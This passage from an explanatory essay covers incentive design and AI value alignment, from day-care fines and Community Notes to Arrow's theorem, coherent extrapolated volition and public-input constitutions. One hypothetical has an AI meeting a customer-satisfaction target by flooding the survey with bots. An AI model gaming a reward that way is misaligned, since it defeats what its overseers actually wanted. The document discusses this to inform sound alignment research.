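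The advice to pay a fixed wage also depends on people doing reasonable work without a bonus. It would be bad advice for an employer whose staff did nothing unless paid for each result.

### A fine that made parents later

A reward or penalty can also change how people understand their situation. Gneezy and Rustichini (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents came late. They first counted late arrivals for four weeks without a fine. Six randomly chosen centres, where the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the count continued for another four.

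The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of lateness. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents who were late too often risked an unknown response, perhaps losing their child's place. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, they could infer that nothing worse would happen. This would explain why lateness rose over several weeks, as parents tested the centre's reaction, and why it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents may also have felt less guilty about keeping a teacher late once they were paying for it.

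Ten centres is a small sample, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked. Other researchers later described a similar day-care centre in an online survey, and respondents said a fine would make them late less often. Their answers are weaker evidence than records of real arrivals, but they are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire. The last column may matter most for design, because it shows that an institution that tries out a reward cannot assume that withdrawing it will restore the old behaviour.

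### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Designers can attach a reward to something closer to what people value, instead of weakening it. Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the public only those that score well. At first a note needed a large majority of favourable ratings, so a big enough group could promote notes that suited its own side. In February 2022 the company switched to *bridging*, which favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

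The new method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here μ is a baseline, *i*(rater) is how generous the rater is, and the two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of disagreement that the program infers from past ratings. The product of the *f* terms accounts for people liking notes from their own side. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's helpfulness, and X shows the note if this reaches 0.40.

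Suppose 95% of raters belong to one camp, at +1 on the scale, and 5% to the other, at −1. All raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.2.

| | Larger camp finds it helpful | Smaller camp finds it helpful | All raters | *i*(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 86% | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |

If a note needs 84% approval, only A appears. Under bridging, only B does.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. A score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649, but the share of hostile interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Hostility may have risen because a second reward in the system was working against the first. Newcomers earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the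 eventual consensus, and it is easier to spot a flaw in a note than to check that its sources support it.

The evidence that the notes got better is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. Bertani and colleagues also could not rule out other causes, because X was changing in other ways at the same time.

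Agreement between opponents is only a proxy for accuracy. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) cites early research suggesting that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. But opponents may rarely agree about the most divisive posts, which are often the ones that most need correcting. According to Bertani and colleagues, only about 13% of posts for which someone has written a note ever display one, and the note appears after 26 hours on average. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about 6 hours. If half of the remaining reposts came in each further 6 hours, about 95% of all reposts would have happened before a note appeared at 26 hours.

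Researchers disagree about how effective the displayed notes are. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) finds that the notes reduce views, reposts, likes and replies, especially when they appear early. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first estimated a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

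The system also depends on honest volunteers. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), having 5% to 20% bad raters was enough to ruin the results, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Volunteers may also lose interest, because most of their notes never appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

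### Changing what a feed rewards

Platforms could apply the same idea to the whole feed. Since the audit of Twitter's engagement ranking, experiments have tested alternatives on people's real feeds. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, with a version in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked posts for American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four.

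For a week, some participants saw far fewer flagged posts and others saw more, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X, though their study could have missed small changes.

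In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, testing five alternatives to the rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X on 9,386 users over six months. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added news from credible sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that supporters of both parties were likely to value.

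On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. A broader index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, so the average person with an altered feed was less hostile than about 51% of the control group. General trust in other people rose slightly, but support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

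These benefits are small, and the worse experiences show that even a well-meant measure can leave out something users care about. But the time figures are evidence that a platform can become less divisive without losing its audience. The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues could alter only what people saw on desktop computers, and their experiment, like the Twitter audit, could not show how writers would respond. Politicians and journalists might become more constructive to reach millions, or they might learn to phrase attacks in ways the program rated as compassionate.

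Timing may matter too. In 2023, before these experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, according to a summary by Nature Asia. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. A blog post about the study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reports that the share who prioritised issues that Republicans consider important rose by 4.7 percentage points. Moving people off the algorithmic feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, so removing the incentive did not undo its effects, as with the day-care fine.

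### Several measures or one

A government pursues many things at once, so no single measure is likely to be enough. In 2019 New Zealand presented a "Wellbeing Budget". Ministries seeking new money had to explain how their proposals would affect matters such as health, housing, social ties and the environment, as well as the economy. The budget included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. A 2020 law required governments to state wellbeing objectives for their budgets and the Treasury to report on the country's wellbeing at least every four years.

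This changed what ministries had to argue for, but it is hard to say whether it made New Zealanders better off, because the government already wanted to spend more on mental health and the pandemic began less than a year later. The measures had no fixed weights. If one proposal would improve housing and another would clean up rivers, ministers had to choose between them and defend the choice. That left room for favouritism, but it made the system harder to game, because no ministry could guarantee its funding by raising a single score.

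An AI system that learns from reward usually needs to be given in advance how much each goal counts. *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, Socher's opinion article for the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting, describes a simulated economy in which an AI planner learned to set taxes. Its reward was equality multiplied by productivity. If equality runs from 0 to 1, an economy with equality of 0.5 and productivity of 100 scores 50, and one with 0.9 and 60 scores 54. The planner would therefore choose the second, although it produces 40% less. People would disagree about that choice, but the formula determines it before anyone has seen the result. The formula also gives no weight to the environment or to whether people are miserable.

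Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, argues that people must agree on what "solved" means before they ask a very capable AI system to solve a problem. A system told only to raise customer satisfaction at a call centre might send a million bots to fill in the survey, or give $10,000 to everyone whose order failed. People who asked it to solve inequality would need to specify whether they wanted equal incomes or equal opportunities, and how much growth they would give up. He proposes a new profession, "reward engineering", whose members would turn such aims into precise specifications and look for ways a system could meet them without doing what anyone wanted.

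He is right that a vague request leaves important choices to the system, but he also says that people must find every case in which it could go wrong, and nobody can do that for a whole economy. People may be just as far from agreeing fully on what counts as success. Those who disagree about how equal incomes should be might still agree that a plan has failed if it makes everyone poorer. They could ask an AI system for proposals, rule out those that fail in ways they all recognise, and vote on the rest. This would be slower than letting the system act, but people would not have to define success completely at the start.

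### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), traces many of these failures to the way institutions describe what people want. Someone joins a social media platform hoping for meaningful connection. The recommendation program records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the stock market as quarterly revenue. At each level, the measure carries less information about connection. An AI system that did exactly what the company asked would only pursue the wrong measure more effectively. Edelman and colleagues therefore want *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with people's values at the same time.

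They criticise the two usual ways of describing values. A list of preferences looks the same whether someone scrolls for hours out of love or addiction. It also leaves out people's reasons. One group may rank free speech above protection from harmful speech because it cares about finding the truth, while another ranks them the other way round because it cares about human dignity. The groups could argue about those reasons and perhaps find a compromise, but the lists make their disagreement look like a difference in taste. Written principles, such as those that AI companies give their models, can include reasons, but the model still has to work out what the words mean in each new case.

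Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "courageous" does. A thick model would record what a value consists of, why people hold it and how it relates to other values. It should distinguish values from fads and addictions, and represent things that people value together, such as trust within a community. It should also help people apply old values to new situations. For example, an assistant asked for health advice might learn that the user wants energy and joy, not simply the longest possible life.

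They concede that this work is "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. The hardest step may be turning a description into a reward. Suppose a platform had an excellent account of friendship, including honesty and mutual trust. To promote posts that encourage friendship, it would still need a way to measure how well they do so, and people could game that measure. A better description would not prevent gaming, but it would make it easier to notice, because people could compare the measure with what it was supposed to represent.

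### Conduct, checks and revision

A designer can reward results or conduct. Rewarding results leaves people free to find better methods, but it also rewards cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating. A school that rewards conduct, such as an hour of discussion each day, makes that kind of cheating pointless, but teachers could comply by holding dull discussions. Rewarding conduct is better when supervisors can recognise good work as it happens. If they can't, but the outcome is easy to verify, it is better to reward results.

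To detect gaming, an institution needs a second measure that carries no reward. A school could give a few randomly chosen pupils an unfamiliar test each year and not use the results to set teachers' pay. If scores rose on the usual test but not on the unfamiliar one, the school would have reason to suspect drilling. The evaluators who judged 160 Community Notes provided such a check. These checks can be cheap because they can be small.

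Somebody must then be able to change the measure. The people it rewards are often the first to know how others are gaming it, but those who profit have a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders are more independent but slower to notice. Edelman and colleagues point out that regulation can take years or decades while technology changes much faster. An institution could let an independent body suspend a measure quickly but require wider agreement to replace it. This would limit the damage from a bad measure without letting a few people suddenly redirect everyone else's efforts.

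### Designed rewards as social control

Someone who ranks people's feeds to make them feel warmer towards their political opponents is trying to change their politics without persuading them. About three quarters of Piccardi's participants did not notice that the browser extension had affected their experience. They had agreed to take part in a study, but users of a platform that adopted such a ranking might never learn of it. Hostility is also sometimes deserved. If one party were planning to rig an election, a ranking that hid angry posts about the plan might also hide accurate warnings.

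Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions, but say they want to make conflict constructive, not to remove it or make people agree. This aim is reasonable but not always neutral, because treating both sides alike helps whichever side is behaving worse.

Defenders can also say that no feed is neutral, since every ranking favours some posts and even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking can shift political views whether or not anyone intended it to. This argument is a good reply to people who would leave engagement ranking alone because they oppose manipulation. But it is a better argument for choosing a ranking openly than for letting a company or a government choose one in private.

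Another answer is to let users decide. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested whether participants could distinguish feeds ranked by the values they had rated highest in a questionnaire from feeds ranked by engagement. Such tools greatly reduce a designer's power over any one person. But some people would choose a feed full of attacks on their opponents, and bridging can do little for a divided public if only those who already want it switch it on.

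Openness offers some protection where individual choice won't work. X told Community Notes contributors that it was abandoning majority rule, and it publishes the system's code and data, so outsiders can look for bias and complain if they find it. Publishing this material also helps people who want to manipulate the ratings, and it doesn't give critics the power to make the company change anything.

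Giving up rewards would not necessarily leave people freer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers use rules in place of incentive pay, so employees whose work is hardest to measure tend to get a fixed wage and the strictest limits on what else they may do during working hours.

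## What could count as a goal of humanity

Anyone who designs a reward for a whole society has to decide which goal it should serve. For that goal to belong to humanity and not just to the designer, it has to be connected to what individual people want, judge or accept. One way to connect them is to add up people's preferences.

### Adding up preferences

On this view, humanity's goal is the option that comes first when some method combines everyone's rankings. Suppose a population has to decide whether AI systems should favour liberty, security or equality when these conflict, and it divides into three groups.

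| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Liberty | Security | Equality |
| 35% | Security | Equality | Liberty |
| 25% | Equality | Liberty | Security |

Liberty beats security by 65% to 35%, security beats equality by 75% to 25%, and equality beats liberty by 60% to 40%. Every group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If people vote on two of the goals and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes chooses the goal.

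The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard version of his result. If there are more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all five of these conditions:

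- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they put other options.

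One can drop the first condition if people's preferences have enough in common. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as no, some and total surveillance, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. This wouldn't help the three groups above, because the middle option on such a line is never anyone's last choice, while liberty, security and equality are each the last choice of some group. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a single line, but it is hard to see what line these three values would lie on.

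Dropping independence allows methods such as the Borda count, which here would give three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Among 100 people, security would get 210 points, liberty 205 and equality 185. But people can change the result by misreporting their preferences, an objection Borda is said to have answered by saying that he intended his method for honest people. If ten of the forty who favour liberty pretend to like security least, liberty wins with 205 points, against 200 for security and 195 for equality, although nobody has changed how they rank liberty against security. If all forty do this, equality wins, which is the result they like least.

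People could also give more information than a ranking by grading each goal from "excellent" to "terrible". Comparing the goals' middle grades meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another helps only if the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

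The theorem shows that no method always works, but many actual sets of preferences do produce a clear ranking. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Suppose we add a fourth option to the example, a war that kills nearly everyone, and all three groups put it last. Any method that meets the weak Pareto condition will rank it below the other three. A population can have a clear collective view of what to avoid even when it has no collective first choice.

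### Whether humanity could be an agent

To pursue a goal, a group also has to make judgements, for example about which plan will work. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this raises a similar problem. In one of its examples, the workers who own a company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

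| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for giving up the pay rise has majority support, but every worker rejects giving it up. The majority's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each worker's own answers are consistent.

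List and Pettit prove that other methods have the same problem. They consider methods that accept any consistent set of individual judgements and treat all people and all questions alike. If the questions include two separate claims and whether both are true, no such method can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its answers.

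A group can avoid contradictions by requiring a very large majority. With *k* connected questions, it is enough to accept only the answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support. The workers have four questions, so their threshold is three quarters. They would agree not to give up the pay rise and would have no collective view about anything else. With a hundred connected questions, the threshold would be 99%, and humanity would have collective views on very little.

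The workers could instead vote only on the three reasons and accept the conclusion that follows. They would then buy the guard, although all of them oppose it. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in a way like this is an agent in its own right, rather than a collection of people, as it would be if it just counted votes on each question. His reason is that such a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Critics reply that the group may be less independent of its members than it looks, because its judgement may be the result of one member's tactics. For example, Worker 1 could foresee the outcome and defeat the plan by falsely denying that the danger is serious.

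Humanity is not now an agent by Pettit's standard, because no procedure makes its decisions consistent, and its states and companies often try to defeat each other's plans. It could come closer if some institution held people to what they had already decided. But that institution might then use very powerful AI to pursue something that most or even all people rejected.

### What people would want if they knew more

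People's preferences often rest on mistakes, so one could try to combine what people would want if they weren't mistaken. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, even though he decided on A.

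A superintelligent AI would extend this to everyone by modeling each person and predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the predicted wishes that people shared, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

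The AI would also have to track how much to trust its predictions. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable someone's future wishes are, *muddle* for how much they contradict each other, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. All three should make the AI less willing to act, and much more so when the request is to do something than when it is to prevent something. Suppose that people living now, extrapolated very far, would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons they could not understand today. The AI probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but it should not fill their lives with more. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop rather than guess.

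The proposal gets harder to apply when someone's desires conflict with who he wants to be. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, because Fred would be horrified by the idea if he hated Steve less. Few people would disagree, but the conclusion relies on Fred's wish to become gentler, and not everyone has that wish. A man in a blood feud may be ashamed of his pity for the other family and wish that he hated them more, so making him more like the person he wishes to be would make him worse.

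Such cases also make it doubtful that different people's values would converge. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this doubt among the proposal's main problems. Learning more should bring people closer to agreement about facts, but a woman who wants to become more obedient to God and one who wants to become more independent may move further apart as each succeeds. If Taylor is right that reflection often has no fixed result, even one person's extrapolated wishes may depend on the order in which she considers arguments.

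Yudkowsky's design allows for some disagreement. In a later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably be the same. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. If people's extrapolated wishes didn't converge, that alone would not make the AI dangerous, but it could leave the AI with little to do except prevent disasters.

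Nobody could easily check whether the AI had extrapolated correctly. Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that an AI calls for different precautions. But if the AI extrapolated a long distance, people would by definition find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible and could only trust that the AI had understood them.

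### Preferences and values

Adding up preferences and idealising them both assume that preferences are the right place to start. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on that assumption. Peter is very rich and Paul is desperately poor. Paul would like some of Peter's money, and Peter would like to keep it. Now suppose their fortunes are reversed, and Paul wants Peter's money to buy another sports car, while Peter still wants to keep it. Very few people believe that taking from Peter to give to Paul would be equally good in both cases, as it would be if only preferences mattered.

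Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI developers should not treat preferences as if they were values. Like Edelman and colleagues, they object that a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons. They add that people may not have a complete ranking of their options, because some values have no common measure. Suppose a town can afford either to restore an old church or to replant a wood, and one resident cannot say which is better. An extra £1,000 for the church doesn't settle the matter for her, as it would if she thought the two projects equally good. A utility function would misdescribe her, because it would have to rank one project above the other or make them equal.

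Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A system that gives medical advice would follow standards for medical advice, so nobody would have to work out everything its users want. This is much more manageable than finding humanity's utility function. But patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about what good medical advice is, so the problem of combining many people's views remains on a smaller scale. Preferences are also still useful as a warning, because a standard that nearly everyone subject to it dislikes probably has something wrong with it.

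### Agreement without shared reasons

People with different values may still agree on how to live together. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), called one form of this an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants willing faith, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principles even if the balance of power changed.

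A believer convinced that freedom of conscience sends people to hell is a hard case for this idea. Rawls looked for agreement only among "reasonable" views, roughly those whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. This makes agreement much easier to reach, partly because it leaves out the people who reject it. He was also thinking about a single democratic society. How far a similar consensus extends across the world is a factual question, and public consultations can answer a small part of it.

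Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, not true ones, because people disagree deeply about morality, and even someone who had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on people who saw no reason to accept it. Gabriel suggested three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for a worldwide overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method, which raises Arrow's problem again.

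A moral realist can object that a fair agreement may be terribly wrong. People could agree, by a procedure fair to all of them, on principles that let AI-run farms cause animals enormous suffering, because the animals took no part in the agreement. Gabriel's approach doesn't easily resolve this, since someone must decide who counts before the procedure begins. But the alternative is to let someone act on a moral theory that others can't verify, and people have often been sincerely wrong about which theory was true.

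The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a more modest kind of agreement, which he calls *incompletely theorised*. People agree on what to do in a particular case and leave the deeper reasons open. One person may support a law that protects endangered species because God created them, another because they might yield new medicines, and a third because animals have rights. They can pass the law without agreeing on why it is right.

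This works until a case comes up that people did not foresee when they made the agreement. Suppose scientists could wipe out a species of mosquito that spreads malaria. People who supported the law for the sake of human health would probably approve, but people who think every species is sacred would not. Officials can usually deal with such cases slowly, one at a time. A very capable AI system might raise thousands of them in a year, and it could not work out what to do from the original agreement.

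Pettit adds that separate agreements can contradict each other over time. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then votes in September on whether to spend more on everything else. Some members want to pay for defence by cutting other spending, some want to cut defence, and some would raise taxes. Each member's views are consistent, but different majorities may vote for no new taxes, more defence and more of everything else. Leaving the reasons for each decision open doesn't prevent this, because the party still has to decide what its past decisions commit it to.

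### Goals stated in a simpler mind's terms

In the cases so far, the people who hold a goal can understand what happens when someone pursues it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines a case where those who hold the goal cannot. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story as a series of memoirs by the humans, each of whom serves the ants in a different way.

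In the first memoir, the humans do the jobs that ants understand, building bridges and spearing anteaters. When the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans go on building bridges, because they have never studied anything the ants had no use for. In the next memoir, the humans are free to seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, which the ants can't even understand, and release them beside the colonies.

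Tighter rules prevent the farms but also prevent most of the help. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection to them. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use a drug against the fungus that is killing it.

Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom. In one memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans may do anything else to protect it. They fill other planets with laboratories for the ants' defence, yet they can't take the ants there, because that would change the hill. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. This is much like coherent extrapolated volition, but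 extrapolated very far from what actual ants are like. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would have to be very different from an actual ant.

Most of what the humans could do for the ants requires going beyond the ants' concepts, but then the ants can no longer tell whether they are getting what they want.

Unlike ants, people can use open-ended ideas such as health to benefit from knowledge they don't have. A patient who has never heard of viruses can ask a doctor to make her well, and she will notice if she recovers. But open-ended ideas don't settle every case. If a treatment stopped people ageing but slowly replaced their memories, the ordinary idea of health wouldn't determine whether they were well. An AI that answered this for them would be choosing part of their goal, just as de Blanc's translation method set part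 of the goal when it had to place a new part of the corridor.

Conitzer is not confident that people could follow a superintelligent AI's reasoning, even with plenty of time and help. He points out that after a century, people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. If he is right to worry, a goal that people can state today may give a much more capable mind very little guidance.

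### Shared limits instead of a shared goal

Pluralists think the search for one final goal is a mistake. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality and other real goods can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is right for everyone. On this view, humanity needs limits on what anyone may do to others and procedures for settling disputes, which people can share even if their goals differ.

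Much of the case against a single goal also supports the pluralist. The three groups agreed about the catastrophic war even though they could not agree on a first choice. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to forbid something than to pursue it. People can also accept the same limit for different reasons, as Rawls and Sunstein describe. And a society that has only ruled some things out can still change its mind about the rest.

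But limits alone would not have eradicated smallpox. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported a worldwide vaccination campaign, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. This was a goal of humanity in an ordinary sense. Pluralists can welcome such projects, because governments that disagreed about almost everything else could share this one without agreeing on what human life is for.

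A more difficult objection is that limits express values too. A speed limit weighs pedestrians' safety against drivers' time. A ban on AI surveillance favours liberty over security, and the 35% of people who put security first could fairly complain that it places someone else's goal ahead of theirs. Procedures are not neutral either. The United Nations General Assembly gives one vote each to India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, so it treats states as equals but not people.

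Pluralists can admit all this and still claim that some limits are easier to agree on than any final goal. That claim is convincing for a ban on killing most of humanity, but much less so for a ban on surveillance, where people disagree about the limit for the same reasons they disagree about the goal. Pluralists also have to decide how hard a limit should be to change. A limit that nobody could ever revise would be a form of value lock-in, and might do to people what the sacred hill did to the ants. But if a simple majority could replace a limit at any time, the three groups could go round their circle forever, abolishing each protection soon after adopting it.

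## What happens when the public is asked what AI should value

Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave and tried several ways of turning the answers into something developers or governments could use. The trials are small, but they provide some evidence on whether people who disagree on many other things can accept the same principles for AI.

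### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The participants matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

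The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants voted on at least 30 before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, but only 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements. The organisers also removed rules that this kind of training could not put into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

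The organisers then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 65% of the participants. If 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, about 85% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports has almost the same overall approval but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included. Scoring statements this way is a form of bridging, the idea behind Community Notes.

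*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that votes together and so forms one of the groups, but it does little for a minority scattered across both. If 10% of each group objected to a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.81 and be included.

The chosen statements became a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. In the training method, called Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use those judgements as a training signal. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving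 people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Anthropic later added a principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

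These differences are only indirect evidence that the public's model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

Participants mostly agreed. If nobody had passed, the typical statement would have split them about seven to one. But in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain that many of the popular statements were vague. One principle was that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which nobody could oppose but which doesn't settle what those qualities are.

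Vague statements can also hide conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues list two others from the process: that AI should correct historical injustices, and that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. Two people could vote for both and then disagree about whether an AI system that screens job applications should favour groups that employers used to exclude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not say how to weigh one principle against another, which left the weighing to the model.

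### Ranking values by wisdom

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific answers. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

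OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a *values card*, which listed what to pay attention to when acting on the participant's value. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find people in her life with more experience. Another wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda.

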